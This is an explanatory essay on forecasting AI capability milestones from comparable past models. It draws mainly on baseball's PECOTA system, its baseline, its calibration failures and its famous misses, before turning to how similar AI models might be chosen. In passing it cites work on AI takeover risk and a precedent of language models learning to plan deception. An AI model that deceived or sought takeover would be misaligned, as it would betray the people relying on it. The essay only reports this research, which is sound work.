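# Forecasting AI capability milestones from comparable past models, and where the comparison fails

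## Reference classes, comparables and AI milestones

A comparables forecast predicts what will happen to a new case from what happened to the most similar past cases. Baseball analysts have used this method for two decades with PECOTA, which projects a player's coming seasons from the careers of similar earlier players. AI models seem well suited to it because developers release them in succession, evaluators test them, and the results accumulate in public. To estimate when a given ability will arrive, a forecaster could look for past models whose standing in their own time was similar to the newest model's standing now, and see how quickly their successors improved.

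An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which its developer tunes on data by an automatic process called training. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and is a rough gauge of how much a developer put into a model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a model's score also depends on the version of the benchmark, the prompts and tools the tester supplies, the computing budget during the test, the judge and the date.

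A *milestone* is a stated score or ability whose date of arrival someone wants to forecast. For a dated forecast Costa asks for at least a precise target, a variable along which to track progress (calendar time, say, or training compute) and a rule for when the threshold counts as crossed. Loose milestones fail this test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, propose that planners rethink their longer timelines once AI systems can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects". That is a sensible trigger, but "multiweek" could mean two weeks or ten, and nothing fixes how often the system must succeed. A tighter version, good enough to serve as a running illustration, would be the first publicly released model that succeeds half the time on software projects that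 take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. (Evaluators call this length of task a model's 50% time horizon.)

### Forecasting from a reference class

The idea of treating past cases as a class comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), who separated two kinds of information a forecaster may have in *Intuitive Prediction*. A publisher guessing the sales of a new novel knows its author, style and plot, and may also know how novels in general sell. People rely heavily on the first kind of information, even when they have little of it, and neglect the second. In project work, this leads to what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines.

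Their remedy has five steps. The forecaster picks a *reference class*, a set of past cases with known outcomes; works out the average and spread of those outcomes; makes an intuitive estimate for the new case; judges how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before; and pulls the estimate towards the class average by a corresponding amount. In symbols, with *m* for the class average, *x* for the intuitive estimate and *r* for predictability on a scale from 0 to 1:

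forecast = *m* + *r* × (*x* − *m*)

Suppose novels of a certain type sell 8,000 copies on average, and an editor who loves one manuscript expects it to sell 30,000. If the editor's past enthusiasm has correlated only weakly with sales (*r* = 0.3), the forecast should be 8,000 + 0.3 × 22,000, or 14,600 copies. If the correlation were zero, the editor should forecast 8,000 for every such manuscript.

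Reference class forecasting has mainly been used in public works. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles, report that past rail projects overran their budgets by about 40% on average, so a planner with a £1 billion estimate for a new line would start from £1.4 billion. Britain made the method mandatory for the cost estimates of new government-sponsored transport projects. Scholars still argue over whether optimism or plain error causes the overruns, but the correction applies either way, provided the new line resembles the old ones. One of the construction studies in the review found that the method outperformed the alternatives only when the projects in the class were similar enough to the new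 one. Another, on Icelandic roads, found no strong reason to switch because the existing forecasts already worked well enough.

AI milestones are hard to forecast from a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date by which medicine would find an effective cure for leukaemia among problems with little or no usable class, and the first model to reach a 160-hour time horizon is likewise a one-time event. But their report also notes that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare on cost and much easier to compare on percentage overrun, so changing the quantity forecast can create a class where none seemed to exist. For AI, a forecaster can instead estimate how much a model's successors gain over the following year, which has many past examples, and then derive the milestone's date from those gains.

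### A separate class for each case

Ordinary reference class forecasting gives every member of the class an equal say, and every new rail line draws on the same rail projects. A comparables method builds a fresh class for each new case and gives the closest matches more weight. If *y* stands for the outcomes of the past cases and *w* for weights that reflect their similarity to the new one, then:

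forecast = (*w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

If three past films earned $20 million, $50 million and $80 million, weighting them equally gives a forecast of $50 million for a new film. If the new film strongly resembles the first, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 lower the forecast to $35 million. A forecast for a different new film would weight these three differently or use other films.

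One of the better-known tests used films. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, called the approach similarity-based forecasting and found that it predicted film revenue better than regression models, which fit a single equation to all the films. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo recalls working from only a poster, a line or two of description, and ratings of how similar each new film seemed to 40 others. In the paper's second test, on private-equity investments, a proper class of analogies did better than the few that the decision maker already had in mind.

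Similarity can be measured from past data instead of human ratings. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* matches each company in a given year to companies with similar earnings histories and bases its forecast on what those companies went on to earn. This assumes that similar pasts make similar futures more likely. Any comparables method for AI models needs a version of that assumption, which is an empirical claim and could be false.

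Closer matching can also reduce reliability, because fewer past projects share all the matched properties. In a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, accuracy rose but reliability fell as the researchers matched on more properties.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many reference classes, and these can have different base rates. In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a university lecture, Steinhardt (2024) considers a question posed in January 2022 about whether Joe Biden would be president of the United States on 1 November 2024. Of all presidential terms, 84% had run their full four years. Of presidents who had served at least 288 days of a term, 92% completed it. The yearly death rate of 78-year-olds is another possible starting point. Biden belonged to all of these groups, and the records alone do not show which one to use.

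Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they used to treat it mainly as a defect in theories that define probability as frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the main rival theories have the same problem. He thinks part of it goes away if probability is always relative to some condition. The probability given that the president has served 288 days can then differ from the probability given that the president is 78 without contradiction. Forecasters still have to decide which condition to act on.

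In AI, the choice of reference class can change a forecast by years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts models tested on different benchmarks on one capability scale. Since September 2024, the best scores among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. A milestone 28 points above today's best model would be two years away at the first rate and more than four and a half at the second. Few people would now use the slower rate for a new reasoning model, but in the autumn of 2024 only a couple of reasoning models existed, so only the older class had much data.

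A plausible reference class can also mislead more mildly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, cited how quickly earlier benchmarks had saturated once scores began to climb steeply. The best score was 72% when forecasting began, the median forecast was 88%, and the outcome was 81%.

Weighted comparables reduce the problem but don't remove it. Because a past case can count in part, a small change in the definition of the class moves the forecast less. But the forecaster still has to decide which features make two cases similar, and *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) notes that Kahneman and Tversky gave no instructions for this beyond the general rule to use similar cases.

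### Three scales of class for AI

Forecasters have drawn reference classes for AI at very different scales, the widest covering whole technologies, species and institutions. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected classes that might bear on the danger from AI with superhuman general ability: species that met a more capable newcomer, known threats of human extinction, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, and defective consumer products. The estimated chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were combined and interpreted. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the complaint that such exercises end in "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class it favours, but answers that it is still informative to learn which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. That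 seems fair, though it also implies that the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class.

In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one speaker makes the deeper objection that Kahneman's cases were almost as alike as flips of the same coin, whereas people who invoke him on larger questions generalise across processes with entirely different mechanisms. This is a strong objection to using island birds and product recalls as guides to AI.

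A forecaster can also work from a handful of precedents. Steinhardt's lecture notes, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, recommend answering everyday questions by recalling the last three to five times something similar happened and taking the average. If recent homework assignments took 12 to 16 hours, the forecast for the next one is about the same, even if the student plans to finish in seven. The method is called "zeroth-order" because it assumes the world stays roughly constant. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, extends the method to the question of how soon AI systems might pass from safe to potentially dangerous abilities. Its precedents are language models learning to plan deception, nuclear technology moving from peaceful to military uses, and the spread of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The chapter suggests that together these might point to a lag of two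 to five years. It gives no start and end dates for the three cases, so a reader cannot check the range or tell whether a fourth precedent would have changed it.

The smallest scale is that of past AI models, and it is the only one on which a comparables method is practical. There are dozens of models with shared, measurable features, and a program can compute how similar they are. Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker here, since one language model and its successor come out of broadly the same process, but it applies again whenever developers change that process. A plain zeroth-order average would still fail, because the mean score of the last five leading models will usually be lower than the newest model's score, so it would predict a decline. Averaging the *gains* that followed similar models avoids this.

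### Published work on past models

As of December 2026, no published system appears to forecast the milestones of frontier models by matching them to similar past models. The methods chapter by Sarma and colleagues covers expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolation, but has no section on comparables. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts the capabilities of frontier models from past ones and tests six methods on historical data, but all six fit curves to inputs such as release date or compute.

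Matching does appear in work on a related task, estimating missing benchmark scores for existing models. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the technique online shops use to predict what customers will like, treating models as customers and benchmarks as products. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) also uses information about which models were derived from which, on the reasoning that a modified model should score somewhat like its parent. For a set of models all derived from one parent, its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.72. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saw five similar models' results and had to predict a missing score. It often succeeded when it could see the real names of the models and benchmarks, but this advantage depended on what it remembered about them. Such memory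 is a concern when a language model picks comparables for a test on past data, because the model may remember the outcomes.

Other researchers use records of earlier training runs to predict the results of new ones, usually the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), Zhang and colleagues start with a standard formula that gives loss from a model's size and its quantity of training data, then use past runs to predict how far a particular run will depart from it. A forecaster who uses comparables could likewise start with a simple baseline and then correct it using similar cases.

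The most similar work so far is *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026). They gave records of past runs to TabPFN, a general-purpose program for predicting missing entries in tables, and used it to predict the results of runs it had not seen. In one experiment, they used the benchmark results of smaller models to predict those of larger ones, averaged over ten tasks. The typical error was 1.62 percentage points, compared with 3.40 for a standard machine-learning method given the same records. TabPFN still underestimated the strongest of the larger models, which is a drawback for predicting record-high scores.

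Li and Liu also made a forecast in advance, freezing their predictions on 25 August 2026 for a public training run of a model with about 535 billion parameters (the tunable numbers). They used four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large run. Over the next 14 measurements, the average error in loss was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for the project's own formula, and all 14 fell inside the stated 90% range. These are successive readings from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how the range would hold up across many runs. A more telling test of a comparables method used only the four smaller runs. The program's error then rose to 0.0788, worse than the formula's, which shows that its advantage had come from the large run's early record.

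The parts of a comparables forecaster for frontier models exist separately, but any complete version is for now only illustrative. Gaps in the public data would also limit it. In a sample of 62 AI systems, Costa found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a measured time horizon. Another 36 had a compute estimate but no time horizon, and all but one of these were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The remaining 19, all closed models, had a measured time horizon but no compute estimate.

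## How baseball's comparables system works and how well it forecast

PECOTA combined two older ideas. The baseball writer Bill James had devised *similarity scores*, which measure how alike two players are. A pair starts at 1,000 points and loses some for each difference in their career statistics. Vlad, an earlier projection system at the analysis company Baseball Prospectus, sorted players into a dozen or so typical career paths. To build PECOTA in 2002 and 2003, Nate Silver, later famous for forecasting elections, treated every past player's career as its own path and used similarity scores to pick the paths most relevant to a current player. The name stands for Player Empirical Comparison and Optimization Test Algorithm and also refers to Bill Pecota, a light-hitting infielder of the 1980s and 1990s.

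Baseball Prospectus has owned PECOTA since 2003 and keeps its formulas secret. *Bayesian Modeling of Hitting* (2009), an academic paper on the same problem, calls PECOTA a gold standard among baseball analysts but can outline only its general method. The company's own articles supply many of the details. By 2020 the company had dropped comparables from the forecasts, so most of the evidence on how well they worked comes from earlier years.

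### The case against an average career

Most forecasters of the early 2000s averaged a player's last three seasons and adjusted the result for age, using one curve for everybody. The curve rises quickly through the early twenties, peaks at 26 or 27 and then declines. Silver (2004) objected that hardly anyone's career looks like this. He drew four invented careers that average out to the standard curve, though none follows it. "Eddie Early" has his best season at 24, while "Larry Latebloom" is still improving at 30. If slow third basemen who draw many walks tend to age differently from fast outfielders, a forecaster should use the curve for the player's type.

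A single season is a poor guide to a player's type, or even to how good he is. Silver simulated ten seasons of 500 at-bats for a hitter with exactly a one-in-20 chance of a home run each time at bat. The expected total was 25 home runs a season, but the simulated totals ranged from 18 to 33. Silver designed PECOTA to filter out some of this luck by comparing related statistics. Home runs and doubles both depend on hitting the ball hard, so a player with 33 home runs and only 16 doubles had probably been lucky with the home runs.

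Silver also claimed that matching was more accurate than the standard method, and other analysts wanted proof. In *Silver*, a discussion thread about the essay, TangoTiger (2004) invited readers to test the claims. One reader, MGL, pointed out that matching discards data on every player who isn't a close match. MGL had never seen evidence that a player's type predicts anything beyond what his past statistics already predict, and wanted some before accepting that loss. Another reader agreed that similarity probably mattered but asked whether it should be the centre of a forecasting system or only a modest correction to a simpler one.

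### The baseline

PECOTA's first stage was close to that simpler system. As Baseball Prospectus (2012) describes it, the program took a weighted average of the player's past seasons, with less weight on older ones, and then *regressed it to the mean*, which means pulling it towards the average for the league. The article illustrates this with a stripped-down model that has roughly this form:

baseline = (*w*₁*n*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂*y*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃*y*₃ + 1,200 × league average) / (*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃ + 1,200)

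Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the player's results one, two and three seasons ago, *n* is the number of plate appearances (turns to bat) in each season, and *w* is the weight on each season. The formula adds 1,200 plate appearances at the league average to the player's record. A rookie's forecast therefore stays close to average, while a veteran's depends much more on the veteran's own record. This is Kahneman and Tversky's correction, with *r* set by the amount of data. PECOTA's regression step was more elaborate but served the same purpose.

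A baseline like this is already a usable forecast. The analyst Tom Tango turned one into Marcel, a system named after a monkey because it "uses as little intelligence as possible" (Tangotiger, *Marcel 2012*). It takes three years of major-league data, gives recent seasons more weight, regresses the result toward the mean and adjusts for age. It forecasts the league average for anyone who has never played in the major leagues. Marcel uses no comparables, so comparing its forecasts with PECOTA's gives a rough idea of how much comparables and PECOTA's other refinements helped.

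The two systems also came to differ on how quickly old seasons lose their value. Marcel gives the last three seasons weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. For its 2012 forecasts, Baseball Prospectus decided that the weights should fall much more slowly. An ordinary regression of each player's next season on the previous three had suggested weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, but this method treats seasons of 50 and 650 plate appearances as equally informative. When the analysts accounted for playing time, the weights were 1, 0.92 and 0.90.

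A test compared the two methods on simulated players whose ability never changed, so the correct weights were 1, 1 and 1. The method that accounted for playing time recovered those weights. The ordinary regression gave 1, 0.8 and 0.3, so it would discount old seasons even if they were just as informative as new ones. This is good evidence against the ordinary regression, though the weights of 0.92 and 0.90 come from the simplified model.

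The change made less difference to forecasts than it might seem. For example, a hitter might bat 650 times a year in a league that averages 0.260, with an overall rating of 0.300 for two seasons and then 0.220. The formula gives him a baseline of 0.264 with Marcel's weights and 0.267 with the new ones. His own record makes up 60% of the forecast after the change, up from a little over 56%. Baseball Prospectus' *Pebble Hunting* mentions a later revision that shortened the span of past data for pitchers and changed the season weights again.

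### Choosing comparables and using their careers

In the second stage PECOTA searched for players who had looked similar at the same age. Its database held roughly 20,000 batter seasons since the Second World War, along with about 15,000 minor-league seasons converted to a major-league standard. The program compared players on four kinds of feature:

- **Production:** for example, a hitter's batting average, power and walk rate, or a pitcher's strikeout rate
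- **Usage:** career length, and plate appearances or innings pitched
- **Physique:** height, weight and whether the player was left- or right-handed
- **Position:** fielding position for hitters, and starting or relief role for pitchers

James's scores, as usually published, compare whole careers up to a given age. PECOTA mostly compared three-year windows, so it would compare a pitcher's record from ages 35 to 37 with other pitchers' records at the same ages, after adjusting for ballpark and league. According to a March 2014 Baseball Prospectus article, it measured similarity by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two players if each feature is one dimension of a space. When the database held too few good matches, the program accepted worse ones until it had a reasonable number.

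The number of comparables varied over the years. In the 2004 thread, a reader quotes Silver as saying that PECOTA used up to 100, and the 2014 article gives 20, weighted by similarity. Baseball Prospectus showed only a few on its website, which sometimes misled people. When Baseball Prospectus' *Reintroducing PECOTA* announced the 2011 forecasts, a reader noticed that one young pitcher's listed comparables included Nick Adenhart, who had died in 2009 at age 22, and asked whether the program would treat that as a sign that the young pitcher's career might end early. Colin Wyers, who then ran PECOTA, replied that the forecast used many more players than the three displayed, so the effect was probably small. He found 22 players in the database who had died in the year of their last appearance, and promised to remove those seasons from the comparisons.

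The comparables did not replace the baseline. They supplied the ageing adjustment, which Silver called the career path adjustment. For each comparable, the program worked out the baseline that it would have given that player at the time and looked at how the player went on to perform relative to it. The exact formula is secret, but a simple version would be:

forecast = baseline + weighted average of (each comparable's next season − that comparable's baseline)

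Suppose a hitter has a baseline of 0.280 and three comparables. The first beat his own baseline by 0.008, the second fell short of his by 0.004 and the third beat his by 0.009. With similarity weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average adjustment is +0.0046, which raises the forecast to about 0.285. The system applies the comparables' changes to the hitter's own baseline, as would an AI forecaster who averaged the gains of past models' successors.

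This step assumes that players of the 1950s aged much as current players do. Tango had found the same ageing patterns in data from 1979 to 1999 as in data from 1919 to 1999, which supports the assumption for players as a whole but doesn't show that each type of player has kept its own pattern. In *Chat*, an online question session, a reader asked Wyers (2010) whether changes in ageing might be a problem for comparables from earlier eras, and he said he had not yet looked into it.

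The system forecast later years by following the same comparables further into their careers, and these forecasts looked less trustworthy. One reader of the 2014 article listed the forecasts for Joc Pederson, then a 22-year-old prospect, on an overall hitting measure that averages about 0.260. They rose to 0.278 at age 23, dropped to 0.250 at 24 and returned to 0.278 by 26. Another reader defended such dips by saying that many prospects do fail or get hurt, and that the comparables still playing at 26 are those good enough to keep their jobs. That could explain the dip and recovery, but it is also a reason to distrust them, because if the weaker comparables have dropped out by 26, the later average describes a different and better group of players.

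### How accurate the forecasts were

The most direct comparison with Marcel covers the 2010 season. Baseball Prospectus (2010) tested two sets of PECOTA forecasts, one from its annual book and one released by opening day, against Marcel and Sean Smith's CHONE system. It compared forecasts of OPS, the sum of the rate at which a hitter reaches base and the average number of bases he gains per at-bat from hits. League-average OPS fell to 0.746 that year, and every system had forecast a higher figure. The analysts corrected each set of forecasts for this overestimate and then calculated the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

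| System | League OPS forecast | Error per player after correction |
|---|---|---|
| PECOTA, opening day | 0.769 | 0.069 |
| PECOTA, annual book | 0.774 | 0.069 |
| CHONE | 0.769 | 0.069 |
| Marcel | 0.777 | 0.070 |

A difference of 0.001 in one season is negligible. PECOTA did beat Marcel on totals such as runs scored, but according to the article this was largely because the company separately estimated how much each player would play. For pitchers, PECOTA's opening-day forecasts of earned run average (ERA), the runs charged to a pitcher per nine innings, had an error of 1.17. Marcel and the PECOTA forecasts in the book both had an error of 1.21.

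Correcting for the league's scoring level is fair when the aim is to rank players, but nobody could have made that correction before the season. Without it, PECOTA's error per player would have been roughly 0.073, only slightly worse, because the errors specific to each player were much larger than the error shared by all of them. The shared error matters more over a whole league, because only the individual errors partly cancel out. Matching players more closely wouldn't have reduced the shared error, since all the comparables came from earlier seasons with their own levels of scoring.

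A longer test in *Reintroducing PECOTA* covered every season from 1950 to 2010. PECOTA and Marcel had the same error for on-base percentage (0.036) and slugging percentage (0.066), the two halves of OPS, and for ERA (1.22). PECOTA's forecast was closer than Marcel's for 56% of hitters on on-base percentage, 54% of hitters on slugging percentage, and 48% of pitchers on ERA. But the test used a simplified PECOTA, because generating full ageing curves for 60 years of players would have taken too long. It therefore compares the two systems' baselines more than it tests whether matching players to comparable ones improves forecasts.

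PECOTA did worse when Beyond the Box Score, a baseball analysis site, tested forecasts for 545 hitters in the 2015 season. On overall hitting relative to the league, the average error was 0.104 for PECOTA, 0.106 for ZiPS (which also uses comparables) and 0.094 for Marcel. Marcel also beat both systems on the four other measures, and Steamer, a separate system, beat all three. For players with no major-league experience, Marcel predicted league-average hitting and still had the lowest error on overall hitting, though PECOTA was better at predicting how often they would walk or strike out.

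Among the season's best players, ZiPS and PECOTA had smaller errors than Marcel, at 0.059 and 0.068 against 0.069. This result is hard to interpret because selecting players by their 2015 performance favours any system that tends to forecast high. One season also can't settle which system is best. Together, these tests give no sign that comparables made PECOTA's average forecast clearly better than Marcel's. They don't rule out a small benefit, since the systems also differed in their data and ballpark adjustments.

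### Why the ranges were too narrow

Silver thought the range of outcomes was at least as important as the average. PECOTA based each player's percentile forecasts on the spread of seasons, good and bad, that his comparables had gone on to have. A hitter should have one chance in ten of beating his 90th-percentile forecast and one in ten of falling below his 10th, so over many players, 80% should finish between the two. A much higher share would also be a fault, because the ranges would be wider than necessary.

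In October 2010, Baseball Prospectus published a test of these ranges for hitters with at least 300 plate appearances and pitchers with at least 70 innings.

| Share of players the band should hold | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitters | 23.9% | 34.9% | 49.2% | 63.5% |
| Pitchers, by ERA | 18.0% | 29.0% | 37.3% | 50.5% |
| Pitchers, by FIP | 27.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 65.4% |

Almost half of the pitchers had an ERA outside a range that should have contained four-fifths of them. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, the true spread was about 1.4 times the stated spread for hitters and 1.9 times for pitchers.

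PECOTA's main fault was how it used the comparables' spread. A forecast can miss because the baseline was wrong, because the player aged differently from the comparables, or because of luck during the season. PECOTA took its range from the variation among the comparables, but some players had much shorter records than their comparables and therefore much less certain baselines. If the comparables vary with a standard deviation of 0.025 and the player's own baseline is uncertain by a further 0.020, the combined standard deviation is √(0.025² + 0.020²), or 0.032. A band meant to hold 80% of outcomes will hold only 68% if it is based on the 0.025 alone. Wyers planned to add the missing uncertainty before the next season's forecasts.

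Tango had suspected something like this in 2004. A starting pitcher faces far more batters than a relief pitcher, so luck affects his ERA less. Tango calculated that a pitcher of known ability who faces 1,000 batters has a 95% chance of finishing with an ERA between 83% and 118% of his true level. With 300 batters, the range widens to 70% to 135%. Forecasters also know less about a reliever's ability. Yet in a small sample of pitchers, PECOTA's ranges for relievers were only slightly wider than those for starters.

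Playing time also skewed the test. Managers give more of it to players who are doing well, so a sample of hitters with at least 300 plate appearances contains too many good seasons. Of these hitters, 36.7% finished between their 50th and 90th percentiles and 26.8% between their 10th and 50th, when an accurate range would have put 40% in each. Selection helps explain why more hitters finished in the upper range. The article also suggests that there was more uncertainty on the downside than the upside, which PECOTA's method had not accounted for.

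For pitchers, it was also unclear what the range should cover. ERA depends partly on fielding and on the order in which hits happen to come, but PECOTA's ranges mostly covered the pitcher's own skill. The result for FIP, which leaves out most of what fielders do, was much like the result for hitters. Wyers asked readers which kind of range they would prefer, and those who answered disagreed.

### Two famous misses

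Few modern players hit like Ichiro Suzuki, an outfielder who came to the Seattle Mariners from Japan. He seldom walked or struck out, hit few home runs and reached base on unusually many singles. For 2004, PECOTA forecast a batting average of 0.309, with a more than 40% chance that he would finish below 0.300. He hit 0.372 and broke the single-season hits record, which had stood since 1920.

A Baseball Prospectus article from that season attributes the forecast to the comparables. The writer thought Matty Alou and Tony Gwynn were reasonably close matches for Suzuki, and Ty Cobb probably was too, but Cobb played before the database began. The program also matched Suzuki to ordinary singles hitters such as Luis Polonia and Damaso Garcia. When a hitter like that bats above .330 for a season, it is almost certainly luck, and the right forecast is a sharp fall.

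Suzuki's results weren't luck. Hitters who put the ball in play very often usually get a hit on a smaller share of those balls (the correlation between the two rates was about −0.3 that season). Suzuki was near the top of the league in both rates and had succeeded on balls in play throughout his career. Even with the season well under way, the writer expected PECOTA to mark him down again the following winter.

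In its 2010 review of PECOTA's accuracy, Baseball Prospectus acknowledged that most of the system's infamously mistaken forecasts had been of Suzuki. Baseball Prospectus' *Changing Speeds* points out that each new season of data should make a projection system less likely to repeat a mistake. For Suzuki, however, new data could raise the baseline but couldn't produce better comparables. Loosening the matching criteria guarantees that every player gets a list of comparables, but a truly unusual player's list may be full of players who resemble him only superficially.

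The forecast for Matt Wieters failed for a different reason. He was a catcher about to make his major-league debut in 2009, so PECOTA had to rely on his minor-league record. Baseball Prospectus adjusted minor-league statistics using a difficulty rating for each league. Wieters had played in only two, the Carolina League and the Eastern League, and that year the ratings for both were far too high. The Eastern League, which is two steps below the majors, was rated harder than either of the leagues one step below. The adjustment therefore treated Wieters's excellent statistics as if he had achieved them against much better opponents, and the forecast was so high that many people, including Wyers, found it outlandish.

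The 2010 article explains why the mistake was easy to miss. Very few players close to the majors had just one year of statistics split between those two leagues, so the wrong ratings had little effect on other players' forecasts. A wild forecast for one player barely changes the average error over hundreds of players, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal it. Someone had to look at the forecast itself, and there was little time for that. According to Baseball Prospectus's history of the system's production, Silver had run PECOTA on a laptop in a spreadsheet that grew to 26 worksheets and 532 variables. A full run took days, and the whole process took weeks.

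### Comparables today

PECOTA still exists, but comparables are "no longer a part of it at all", according to Goldman (2020), a Baseball Prospectus writer who calls projecting players from similar past players simplistic and inaccurate. Baseball Prospectus still publishes a list of comparables each year as a conversation-starter. In the same week, Judge (2020), who works on the system, announced "a completely new engine, built from the ground up". Neither Goldman nor Judge gives the year PECOTA stopped using comparables.

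Baseball Prospectus's more recent descriptions fit with this. Its article on the 2025 system describes statistical models that estimate a player's rates of strikeouts, walks, singles and other events, with new data on the quality of each pitch. In a test that forecast the 2024 season using only data up to 2023, the 2025 changes reduced the total error for pitchers by more than 341 runs. Neither the article nor the company's summary of the system in *PECOTA 2026* (2026) mentions comparables.

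ZiPS still forecasts from comparable players. Its developer, Dan Szymborski, describes the method in FanGraphs' *The 2026 ZiPS Projections Are Almost Here!* (2025). The program sets a baseline for each player, then searches about 185,000 hitter baselines and 152,000 pitcher baselines for similar ones. It measures similarity by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together. For Cal Raleigh, a power-hitting catcher who is hard to match, the closest comparables included Johnny Bench and Gene Tenace in the early 1970s. The program then builds a small forecasting model from a large group of similar players.

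Szymborski reports that ZiPS works significantly better over the long run when it compares players with others of their own type, and that choosing the method for picking comparables took about a year of continuous computing. He gives no figures for the improvement, so the claim is hard to compare with the public tests, but he has had far more data to check it with than any outsider.

He also warns against reading a list of average forecasts as a forecast of the season's leaders. For 2025, ZiPS gave only one hitter an average forecast of 0.300 or better. But the ranges around all the forecasts implied that about 15 hitters would finish above that mark, because some of those forecast just below it were bound to have good years. The actual number was 13.

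## Choosing which past models are similar

An AI model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, stay the same after release, so a forecaster can't follow one model's changes over time the way they could follow a baseball player's through a career. Improvement comes from one model to the next, and the forecaster has to decide which series of models to follow before looking for past cases that resemble the new one.

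### Whose gains to count

The narrowest option is to follow a single model and measure how much it improves with better prompts, better tools or more computing time per answer. These gains are partly predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used small models to predict how well larger ones would do on maths problems with and without step-by-step reasoning. But developers replace their leading models within months, and the first model to reach a 160-hour time horizon will almost certainly have new weights.

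A forecaster could instead follow a *model line*, one developer's succession of models, and measure how much higher the successor scores than the original after a fixed period. A model line is the closest equivalent to a career, because a developer's staff, data and computing resources carry over from one model to the next. But deciding which model succeeds which can be difficult. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* uses data on 84 models, 11 of which OpenAI released between January and August 2025. GPT-4.5 came out in February, and its successor could be GPT-4.1 or o3, both from April, or GPT-5, from August.

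The choice of successor can considerably change the measured rate of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on its capability scale, and GPT-5 scores about that much higher than GPT-4.5. Treating GPT-5 as GPT-4.5's successor gives a typical year's progress in six months, while treating o3 as the successor splits that gain across two steps. One way to avoid choosing a successor is to compare the developer's highest score among released models on a given date with its highest score 12 months later.

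The broadest option is to follow the frontier, meaning the best model from any developer. This fits the milestone exactly, since it doesn't matter which developer reaches it first. But there is only one frontier, so its past cases are all periods in the same history. The frontier's gain can also differ from every individual developer's gain. Suppose two developers' best models score 100 and 96, and a year later the first developer's best model scores 108 and the second's scores 110. The developers have gained 8 and 14 points, but the frontier has gained 10, from 100 to 110.

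The model line seems the best of these for matching. It offers more cases than the frontier does, and it includes the gains from new training that a single model misses. It takes somewhat more work, because the forecaster has to run the method for every developer that might reach the milestone first.

### Measuring distance

The *nearest-neighbour method* forecasts from the *k* past cases closest to the new one. It starts by describing every case with the same features. Those features come in different units, so the forecaster standardises each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a feature measured in trillions would swamp one measured in percentage points. Training compute varies by many powers of ten, so it makes sense to take its logarithm first. The distance between the new case *x* and a past case *i* is then:

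d(x, i) = √( w₁(x₁ − xᵢ₁)² + w₂(x₂ − xᵢ₂)² + … + wₘ(xₘ − xᵢₘ)² )

Each term compares the two cases on one of the *m* features, and *w* is the weight the forecaster gives that feature. A weight of zero removes the feature from the comparison. The forecaster keeps the *k* past cases with the smallest distances and gives each a *similarity score* that falls as distance grows, such as 1/d. The forecaster then averages the outcomes of these cases, using the similarity scores as weights.

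Benchmark scores also need adjusting because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. The *logit*, log(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s%, spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, so that the first rise is nearly four times as large as the second.

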